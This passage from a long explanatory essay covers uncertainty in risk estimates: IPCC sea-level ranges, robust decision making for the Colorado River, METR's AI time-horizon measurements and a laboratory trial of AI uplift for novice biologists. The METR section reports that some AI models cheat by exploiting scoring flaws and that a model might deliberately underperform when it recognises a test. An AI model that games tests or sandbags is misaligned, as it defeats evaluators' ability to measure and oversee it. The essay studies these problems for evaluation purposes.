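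The distributions were then combined in a probability box, or p-box, which takes the lowest and highest values that any of them gives for each percentile. The medium-confidence range uses two distributions and runs from the lower of their 17th percentiles to the higher of their 83rd percentiles. The low-confidence range is built the same way from all four. Each distribution puts at least 66% of its probability inside the range it contributes to, so nobody has to decide which distribution is right. In the invented example above, a p-box would put the chance of more than 1 m between 2% and 80%, instead of at 16%.

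Under very high emissions, the model with collapsing ice cliffs gives 9.5 to 16.2 m of sea-level rise by 2300, while the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 m. As with the control rods, an average of the two distributions would match neither.

The high case depends on emissions as well as ice. Kopp and colleagues note that current policies lead to emissions well below the very high scenario. There was enough research to produce low-confidence projections only for that scenario and a low one, in which the uncertain processes added little. Nobody knew where between those two emissions levels the instabilities become important.

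### What happened to earlier caveats

The first three IPCC assessments left rapid ice loss out of their tables and called it unlikely. By the fourth, satellites had recorded changes that the ice-sheet models could not reproduce, and the report omitted both a best estimate and a likely range for future sea level. The fifth gave a likely range again, with a written caveat that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre.

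Kopp and colleagues examined how five regional assessments used that range and caveat. All five relied on the Fifth Assessment Report's figures and had no IPCC author to help interpret them. Four treated the likely range as having a 90% probability, and one treated it as having a 66–100% probability, the official definition. None used the chapter's intended meaning of about 66%. Four of the five made some allowance for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one cited the caveat as the reason.

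Five assessments are a small sample, but the result resembles what happened to the error bounds in the notes under WASH-1400's graphs. The Sixth Assessment Report therefore puts the low-confidence figures in the main tables and graphs, beside the likely range. In its summary for policymakers, a dashed line labelled "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" shows the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence case. The label is unfortunate because a reader who sees only the graph will probably conclude that the IPCC found the probability to be low. The IPCC's definition of such outcomes also includes those whose probability is "not well known", which is the part that applies here.

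### The experts' estimates

The expert estimates behind the low-confidence case came from *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019). At workshops in the United States and Britain, 22 specialists gave uncertainty ranges for snowfall, surface melting and the flow of ice into the sea. They did this for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, under warming of 2 °C and of 5 °C by 2100.

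Bamber and colleagues weighted experts by their performance on "seed" questions, whose answers the analysts could find out but the experts did not know. The analysts for NUREG-1150 had instead given their experts equal weight. An expert scored well if the true answers fell inside the stated ranges about as often as they should and the ranges were narrow enough to be informative. This is much like weighting climate models by past skill. In their 2016 commentary, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke argued that when scientists cannot test a model against measurements, they can still test the experts who judge its uncertainty. They also found that a standard statistical test would reject the results of a simpler method, averaging the experts' percentiles, as inaccurate for 18 of 33 expert panels.

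For 5 °C of warming, the weighted experts' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was 51 cm, with a 95th percentile of 178 cm. For 2 °C, the figures were 26 cm and 81 cm. The medium-confidence medians in the Sixth Assessment Report for very high emissions are 13 cm for Greenland and 12 cm for Antarctica. The scenarios and baselines differ slightly, but the experts' 5 °C median is about twice the sum of the report's two medians.

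The experts also judged whether extreme losses would tend to occur together, for example whether very fast ice flow in Greenland would make extreme melting there more probable. Including these links, the climate equivalent of common-cause failures, raised the estimates by about 15%.

Bamber and colleagues added the other sources of sea-level rise and put the 95th percentile for 5 °C of warming above 2 m. The Sixth Assessment Report gives a similar figure, 2.3 m, but this is not independent evidence, since the IPCC used the same elicitation. Unlike the IPCC, Bamber and colleagues present their figure as a probability, which implies at least a 5% chance of more than 2 m of rise with that much warming.

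The IPCC authors' caution has some support. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (2018) says that experts' probabilities are useful when analysts can calibrate them against known data, but warns that this is hard for events that nobody has observed and whose causes are poorly understood. An expert who judges this decade's snowfall well may have no special insight into collapsing ice cliffs. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* (2017) reports that Antarctic projections also depend considerably on the shape of distribution that analysts fit to the experts' answers, especially in the tails, which matter most to a planner worried about 2 m of sea-level rise. Scoring experts is still better than trusting their reputations, but a good score supports the 95th percentile much less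 than it supports the median.

### Objections to the two scales

Fox-Kemper and colleagues describe their sea-level ranges for 2050 as "likely (medium confidence)". It is unclear what "medium confidence" adds. It might mean that the probability could really be 50%, that new research may change it, or only that the evidence is of middling quality. Harris argues that no interpretation of the two terms fits all of the guidance on how authors should use them.

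Harris also objects that value judgements enter the findings unseen. Authors can often choose between a precise statement with lower confidence and a vaguer one with higher confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledge that authors can frame a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed dangers, and that the choice affects which information it emphasises. An author most worried about false alarms would lead with 1.01 m, while one worried about a low-lying city would lead with 1.60 m. The guidance addresses this through the traceable account, which works well for people who read the chapter, but those who read only the summary never see it.

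Harris discusses a reform that would let authors assign several likelihoods to the same statement, each with its own confidence level. The sea-level table comes close to this, with a narrow range at medium confidence and a wide one at low confidence. Harris finds the meaning of "confidence" unclear in this proposal too, but readers can use the two ranges without settling that question because the table shows which processes each range includes.

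Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, makes the more basic criticism that scientists use words where they should calculate. Cooke, who developed the scoring method for experts and was one of Bamber's co-authors, takes an example from a 2010 report by the US National Research Council. The report drew a conclusion from six statements, each rated high or very high confidence on the IPCC's older scale, where "high confidence" meant at least an 8 in 10 chance. If each statement has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how they are related, and the confidence ratings don't provide enough information to calculate it. Cooke argues that "deep uncertainty" has become an excuse for not quantifying, although specialists have long known how to express partial belief as probability.

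The 2010 guidance removed the numbers from the confidence scale. This stops readers from treating confidence as a probability but does not help them combine findings, so Cooke's objection still applies to a chain of statements with only confidence levels. It applies much less to the sea-level projections, which include four distributions and the bounds around them and leave out only the weights for the distributions. Cooke would want the weights too, since someone unsure whether a probability is 0.1 or 0.5 can put a distribution over that range and take the average. Kopp and colleagues reply that reasonable analysts may have no confidence in any particular weights, and that a method such as cost-benefit analysis can mislead if it treats one distribution as settled.

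Other scientists have continued to produce single distributions. Horton and Grandey put the 95th percentile of sea-level rise by 2100 at 1.9 m under high emissions. Such a figure is convenient for an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall, but officials have also found ways to choose without one. California's 2018 guidance, which predates the Sixth Assessment Report, told planners to use the 83rd percentile for projects that could tolerate some risk, and an extreme scenario to which its scientists had attached no probability for projects that could tolerate almost none. Planners had to decide how much a flood would matter, without having to weight the ice-sheet models themselves.

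## Water planning on the Colorado River

California's officials planned for an extreme rise in sea level without first agreeing how likely it was. Robust decision making is a formal method for planning this way. It is meant for deep uncertainty, when the parties to a decision cannot agree on a risk model or on probabilities. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper began developing it at RAND, a US research institute, in the early 1990s, while working separately on problems such as climate change and the end of communism in eastern Europe. They describe it as a search for actions that would work reasonably well across a very wide range of futures, rather than the best action for the future analysts expect.

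One of its largest applications is on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. Seven US states share the river, and their legal claims add up to more water than it has carried over the past century. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began studying supply and demand up to 2060. RAND did much of the technical analysis for the Bureau's resulting report, *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012).

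### Testing plans in 23,508 futures

Analysts start by listing the possible plans and deciding what would count as failure. For the river, they worked with state officials and other experts to set failure thresholds for water deliveries, electricity, wildlife and even the number of days suitable for boating. Two of the thresholds were especially important:

- **Lee Ferry**, the point in Arizona that divides the upstream states from the downstream ones. Deliveries fail if less than 75 million acre-feet pass it in any ten years. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.)
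- **Lake Mead**, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. It fails if its surface drops below 1,000 feet above sea level in any month, since southern Nevada's water authority could not pump from below that level at the time.

The analysts then drew a set of futures from four accounts of how much water the river would carry, each with its own set of possible flow sequences. The right-hand column below shows how often deliveries at Lee Ferry fell short around 2060 with no new measures. The ranges reflect different assumptions about demand.

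| Account of future flows | Flow sequences | Futures with a shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The past century repeats itself | 103 | About 1% |
| Nearly 1,250 years of reconstructed flows repeat themselves | 1,244 | About 1% |
| Wet and dry spells follow the long record, but flows are closer to those of the past century | 500 | 2–8% |
| The climate warms as climate models project | 112 | 17–25% |

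These are incompatible risk models, since the river cannot both behave as it did in the past and dry out as the climate warms. The analysts kept all four. They combined every flow sequence with six scenarios for water demand and two sets of rules for operating the dams after 2026, when the existing rules would expire:

(103 + 1,244 + 500 + 112) × 6 × 2 = 23,508 futures

A computer simulation of the river, with 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users, calculated what would happen month by month in each future. The analysts ran it first without new measures, and then with packages of measures such as desalination and water conservation. In most packages, the simulated managers added a measure only when lake levels or recent flows fell below a set threshold.

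### Scenario discovery

Because 23,508 results are too many to read one by one, analysts use scenario discovery, a statistical search for a few simple conditions that separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it works.

Without new measures, deliveries at Lee Ferry fell short at least once in 19% of the futures. The search found that most of these failures occurred in futures where the river's average flow up to 2060 was below 13.8 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged below 11.2 million.

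Analysts judge such a description by its coverage (the share of all failures that meet the conditions) and its density (the share of futures meeting the conditions that end in failure). Here the coverage was 85% and the density 87%. Out of every 10,000 futures, about 1,900 fail. The two conditions pick out about 1,615 of these, along with about 240 futures that don't fail. When the conditions don't hold, only about 3.5% of futures fail. Looser conditions would include more failures but also more successes.

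The search was also useful for what it left out. Neither growth in demand nor the choice of dam rules made much difference to this failure, so the states did not have to settle their disagreements about population growth to understand it. The results for several kinds of failure, again without new measures, were:

| Failure at least once by 2060 | Share of futures | Conditions that explain most failures (million acre-feet a year) |
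| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortfall at Lee Ferry | 19% | Average flow below 13.8 and driest eight years below 11.2 |
| Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | 47% | Average flow below 15 and driest eight years below 13 |
| Upstream users short by more than a quarter of what they request in a year | 86% | Driest single year below 8.3 |
| Large unmet demand downstream, beyond the states' basic entitlements | 100% | None, because every future fails |

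### Reporting conditions instead of a probability

The Bureau of Reclamation warned against reading the pooled results, including the 19%, as probabilities. As with other climate ensembles, there is no basis for treating every model run as equally likely. The pooled figure also depends on how analysts combine the four accounts. Using the upper figures in the first table, about 9% of futures have a shortfall at Lee Ferry around 2060 if each account counts equally, but only about 4% do if each flow sequence counts equally, because nearly two thirds of the sequences come from the long record.

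The analysts weighted the four accounts equally, then tested other weightings, which changed the conditions for failure only modestly. This makes sense because whether a given drought empties a reservoir in the simulation doesn't depend on how many similar droughts are in the sample. The conditions are therefore closer to the objective part of the estimate than the percentages are, although they still depend on the simulation being right.

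Readers can also compare the conditions with recent flows. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) gives an average flow of 12.4 million acre-feet a year for 2000–2024. This is well below the 15 million in the Lake Mead condition, and a 25-year period with that average must include at least one eight-year run averaging below 13 million. If flows continue as they have since 2000, they will meet both conditions for failure at Lake Mead.

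To make a decision, people still need some idea of how likely the conditions are, but they may not need a precise figure. Suppose a desalination plant costs $2 billion and would prevent $8 billion in losses if the river became very dry, and none otherwise. On average, the plant is worth building if the chance of a very dry river is above 2/8, or 25%. Two officials who put that chance at 40% and 90% can therefore still agree to build it.

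Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, did a more elaborate version of this calculation for the whole river in 2015. It covered a group of futures in which supply declines severely. If managers gave these futures a probability of about 30% or more, the measures in the 2012 study would probably not be enough, and managers would need larger changes such as water pricing and markets. Readers of a report that gives this threshold only have to judge whether the probability is above or below 30%, though the threshold is of little help to someone whose own estimate runs from 10% to 60%.

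Some measures were worth taking whichever account of the river was right. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, list urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination as consistently effective. They include ocean desalination among the options that could play a role if more investment were needed.

### Do the chosen futures hide probabilities?

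Critics object that analysts who refuse to assign probabilities still do so implicitly when they choose which futures to run. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, a study of water users in the Colorado basin, examines the common practice of sampling uncertain factors evenly and independently. This practice may not reflect how the river and its users behave, and it could change which factors seem most important and which policies seem most robust. For example, rivers with low average flow also tend to have worse droughts. An analyst who samples the two independently will run too many futures that combine high average flow with severe drought, and may recommend a plan suited to them.

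Planning for the period after 2026 involved many such choices. The Bureau of Reclamation again used a non-probabilistic method, because scientists did not agree on how likely different flows were. Its analysts took 400 flow sequences from five collections. They used three collections whole and drew the rest from the other two with an algorithm that repeatedly picks the sequence least like those already chosen. Before drawing from the largest collection, they removed 996 of its 5,600 sequences as too wet. They considered such high flows dubious and did not want to shift the whole set towards wetter futures.

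This may well be good hydrology, but it is a judgement about probability. The algorithm is also designed to favour unusual sequences, so the share of the 400 futures in which a plan fails is even less like a probability than the 19% was. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reports complaints that the flow estimates in the resulting set did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change.

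No choice of futures is neutral, but how serious this objection is depends on what the analysts report. It is serious for a claim such as "this plan works in 80% of futures", but much weaker for a claim that a plan fails when flows drop below a certain level, provided the futures include enough cases above and below that level. Analysts can also show the results for each collection separately and publish their reasons for leaving futures out, as the Bureau of Reclamation did for the wet sequences, so that readers who disagree can add those futures back.

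### Do the worst cases decide everything?

If officials choose the plan with the best worst-case result, the driest future in the set determines their choice. Anyone who wants a more expensive plan can then get it by adding a drier future.

Robust decision making does not require this rule. Analysts can instead count the futures in which each plan performs acceptably, or compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan. A future so dry that all the plans fail about equally badly has little influence on a comparison by regret, because no plan does much worse than the best one. But an extreme future can still weigh heavily if one expensive plan succeeds in it and the others fail.

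Adaptive plans delay expensive measures until there are signs they will be needed, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some of the adaptive plans for the Colorado still spent too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. In one group of dry futures, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year, while one with more environmental measures cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The choice between them depends partly on how likely the dry futures are and partly on how much people value a reliable supply.

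Futures in which every plan fails are still worth reporting, because they show that officials need more options. The Bureau of Reclamation warned in its *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), a federally required environmental review, that under critically dry conditions even unprecedented cuts in deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs. By then Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held about 12.5 million acre-feet, less than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

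After four years of talks, the seven states had still not agreed on long-term rules. The federal government instead proposed a ten-year framework with operating guidelines that last two years at a time (Holland & Hart, *Feds release post-2026 Colorado River plan*, a law firm's summary). The method can help people agree on a plan when they disagree about the river's future, but it cannot settle who takes the cuts, which the states were also negotiating.

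### What AI would need

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the approach for AI. It proposes generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that perform well in almost all of them, instead of preparing for the few that seem most likely. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the method's suitability for frontier AI as largely untested.

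The biggest difference between the two cases is that AI risk analysts have no agreed simulation. On the Colorado, people disagreed mostly about how much water would flow into the river. Once analysts had chosen a flow sequence, they could work out the lake levels with a single simulation that the Bureau of Reclamation and others had already used in many studies. For AI, people also disagree about what the simulation should assume, such as how far an AI model's help with laboratory work raises the chance of an epidemic. Analysts would need to run every plan through several simulations with different structures. Otherwise they would be exploring thousands of input values while assuming that one disputed risk model was correct.

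They would also need specific plans to compare, such as releasing an AI model to everyone, releasing it only to vetted users, or waiting for better safeguards. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as failure, and that is harder when the failure is a small increase in the risk of an epidemic than when it is a lake dropping below a pump. And they would need defensible ranges for quantities that nobody has measured, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack. If that range runs from ten to a million, analysts using scenario discovery may learn only that plans fail when there are many attackers.

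An adaptive plan for AI would need warning signs that appear early enough to act on. River managers have flow gauges and lake levels, and reservoirs usually take years to empty. Even so, the Bureau of Reclamation found that the outlook for the end of 2026 had worsened between the start of its modelling and the publication of its draft plan. AI models change much faster than reservoirs. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), other people can keep copies, so the developer can't undo the release if a warning sign appears later.

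## Time-horizon measurements of AI capability

The nearest thing to a gauge of an AI model's capability is its time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

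METR publishes a 95% interval with its estimates, but the interval leaves out some kinds of uncertainty about an AI model's capability that may be larger than the kinds it covers.

### From task times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took people seconds, and the longest took up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length was the geometric mean of their successful times, except for 21 tasks, whose lengths the researchers estimated. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

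For each AI model, they fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length, and *h* and *β* are fitted parameters. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls with each doubling of *t*.

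In an invented example, an AI model succeeds on 15 of 20 tasks that take people 15 minutes, and on 5 of 20 tasks that take four hours. Its odds are 3 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 3 on the long ones, so the curve crosses even odds halfway between them on the logarithmic scale:

*h* = √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes

The same curve gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 10 minutes. This gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

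With only 20 tasks of each length, luck affects the horizon estimate a good deal. If the AI model had succeeded on 8 of the four-hour tasks instead of 5, its horizon would be 114 minutes, and with 2 successes it would be 38 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues estimated this sampling error with a bootstrap, which treats the data as a stand-in for the population it came from. Their tasks were grouped into families of related problems. They drew families at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then drew tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. They repeated this 10,000 times, refitting the curve each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

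### Clustered errors in ordinary benchmarks

Drawing whole families matters because an AI model tends to succeed or fail at related tasks together. Ordinary question-and-answer tests have the same problem. A score of 80 out of 100 has a margin of 8 points either way (twice the standard error) only if the questions are independent. If they come in 20 groups of five, each about one passage, a model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong.

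In 2024 Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed that evaluators of language models use clustered standard errors, which social scientists already used for such data:

SE² = (1/*n*²) × Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*))²

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, *s̄* is the average score and *c* indexes the groups. The formula sums the deviations within each group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction increase SE. For groups of equal size *m*, with a correlation *ρ* between answers in the same group, SE² grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, SE² triples and the margin rises from 8 points to about 14.

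Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that in 83% of the sets of attempts by one AI model at one task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed. METR's kind of curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Running the same task ten more times therefore adds much less information than adding ten new tasks.

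In 2025 Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly asked the statistician Andrew Gelman why so many published scores have no uncertainty interval. Gelman did not know, but suggested rerunning an evaluation from different starting points to get a rough lower bound on one part of the uncertainty. A commenter who works at OpenAI replied that the company does measure error bars internally, and said its publications omit them because of bad convention, laziness and the difficulty of writing for a worldwide audience. The commenter also noted that "sample size" is ambiguous when a test has 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 answers per question and 1 trained AI model.

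That ambiguity is a reason to label the interval, not to omit it. Testers can use ten answers to each question to estimate how much one AI model varies from try to try, and 150 questions to estimate how much its score depends on which questions they picked. They cannot use one trained model to estimate how a second training run would have turned out.

Evaluators still differ in how much they report. METR publishes its analysis code and data along with its intervals, while other evaluators often give only a percentage. The STREAM reporting criteria for dangerous-capability evaluations include stating the uncertainty and the number of runs.

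### Why the intervals widened

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated AI models' time horizons. The table lists four of the new estimates in minutes, with 95% intervals, ordered by the models' 2025 release dates.

| AI model | With 170 tasks | With 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
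| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

With the old tasks, the top of the interval was about 3 times the bottom for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and more than 11 times for Claude Opus 4.5. The old set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to show where the stronger model began to fail. The new set had 31, which cut the ratio for Opus 4.5 to about 4.

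For Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, the estimated time horizon was about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's forum post, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there are few very long tasks and the figures for how long they take humans are often guesses.

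A second invented example shows why the upper end is hard to estimate. Suppose an AI model succeeds on 18 of 20 fifteen-minute tasks and 15 of 20 four-hour tasks. It succeeds more than half the time at both lengths, so its 50% horizon can only be estimated by extending the fitted curve beyond the data, which gives 64 hours. One fewer success on the four-hour tasks would give 23 hours, and one more would give 458. METR's fits are less sensitive to single results because its tasks have many different lengths, but they also become unreliable when extended beyond the data. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

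METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public AI models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The paper estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than a year of progress.

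METR can be surer of the trend than of any single horizon. If its tasks are unusually easy for AI models, every horizon comes out too high, but the growth rate hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of only 166 to 240 days. Still, when METR enlarged the task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new estimate is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR concedes that this is weak reassurance, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks and the two sets shared most of their tasks.

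### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap shows how much a horizon would vary if METR drew other tasks of the same kind and ran the same test again. The interval doesn't include uncertainty from anything that stays fixed across all 10,000 resamples. For example, the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 would have affected every resample, so the interval would not have accounted for it.

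The shape of the curve is also fixed. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. For AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of their estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. More attempts at the same tasks would not have revealed this structural uncertainty if the original curve had been kept.

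Human times are another source of error because the bootstrap treats each task's length as known exactly. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the lengths are expert estimates rather than timings. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 set. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation and found that the intervals widened by a modest 14%, but this covers only random error. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

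Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's human sample is so small and biased, and its tasks so contrived, that we can learn almost nothing from the results. That conclusion is too strong, because a biased sample of people could put every horizon off by the same factor but would not by itself make newer AI models succeed on tasks that older ones failed. The objection is much stronger against reading "27 hours" as an amount of ordinary work.

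Results also depend on elicitation, which is how hard testers try to draw out what an AI model can do. METR first tries a model on a small practice set and picks a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. When METR changed its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both the old and new systems. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes under the old system and 78 minutes under the new one, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes and 6.0 minutes. Both models scored significantly higher under the old system, apparently because its scaffold suited them better.

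Some AI models cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for suspicious attempts by computer and by hand, and several people review them before deciding on a score. In the first invented example, if 3 of the 8 successes on the four-hour tasks turned out to be cheating, rescoring them as failures would lower the horizon from 114 minutes to 60. An interval computed after the review does not include the uncertainty in these decisions.

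An AI model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. If it deliberately did badly on certain tasks, the low scores would be in the original data and therefore in every resample, so the interval could be narrow around the wrong value. Detecting this takes other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or a comparison with its behaviour in ordinary use.

### Transfer to real work

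METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through those two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

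Much of that gap may come from the choice of people used as the human baseline. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who knows the project between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, its figure of two hours falls within that range. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons at 80% success and finds that those on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Familiarity with the project does not seem enough to explain gaps that large. AI models are probably also less reliable on tasks that are ambiguous or hard to check.

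Other results fit this explanation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR had AI models design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless find that AI models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

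### Capability results as lower bounds

A genuine success shows that an AI model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task with the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers provided. After release, thousands of users can look for better combinations of these, and some may train the model further. Testers with a few weeks are unlikely to find the best combination first, so a test result is often a lower bound on what the model can do.

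The bound holds only for similar tasks and if the model did not succeed by cheating or luck. A point estimate can be too high by chance, so the lower end of the interval is the safer figure. For Claude Opus 4.6, a cautious report would say "at least 5 hours on METR's software tasks, with METR's tools", and then give the central estimate of 12 hours. It should not say "at least 5 hours of a software engineer's job", because the difficulties of real work would lower the figure.

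The success rate that matters depends on the use. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar, which is right for an employer who needs reliable work. But it may be too high for judging misuse, since an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. Retrying doesn't always help, though. METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

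A developer who argues that an AI model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound on the model's capability. A low score supports such a bound only if the developer can also show that the testers tried at least as hard as a capable attacker would and that the model was not deliberately underperforming. Both claims rest partly on judgement, as does the separate risk model that converts a capability into a probability of harm.

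## Biological risk: trials and forecasts

Researchers have separately studied the capability and the harm involved in epidemics that someone causes with an AI model's help. A laboratory trial measured how much AI models help beginners, and experts and forecasters estimated in surveys how likely a human-caused epidemic is. Connecting these results requires assumptions about attackers that a trial with volunteers cannot test.

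### From written tests to the laboratory

Much of the early evidence came from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that went wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI models scored 28%, and the latest AI models scored 55–61% on their own. Some of the gap between the novices and the AI models alone may be due to differences between the models, but it suggests that novices often fail to get, or to recognise, a correct answer.

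*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) measured uplift on computer-based work by comparing novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The AI users were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of tasks, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But AI models can do much of that work themselves, which isn't true of work at a laboratory bench. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already objected that information is only one part of the chain leading to harm, and that nobody had shown how better access to it changes the overall risk.

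### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

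The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks, which were harmless stand-ins for the skills needed to make a virus. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). If AI access made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (*P* = 0.76).

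### Not significant, but not zero

The result does not rule out uplift from AI models. The interval includes ratios of both 1 and 2, and the trial had little chance of distinguishing between them. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result at the 5% level, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its chance of detecting a tripling was about 75%.

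The trial is more informative about the absolute difference, which was −1.4 percentage points with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. Suppose a developer had decided beforehand to strengthen its safeguards if AI access let an extra 10% of novices complete the core tasks. The result is reasonable evidence that the effect of mid-2025 AI models was smaller than that, at least for people like these over eight weeks. When few people succeed in either group, a trial can rule out a large difference even if its estimate of the ratio is very imprecise.

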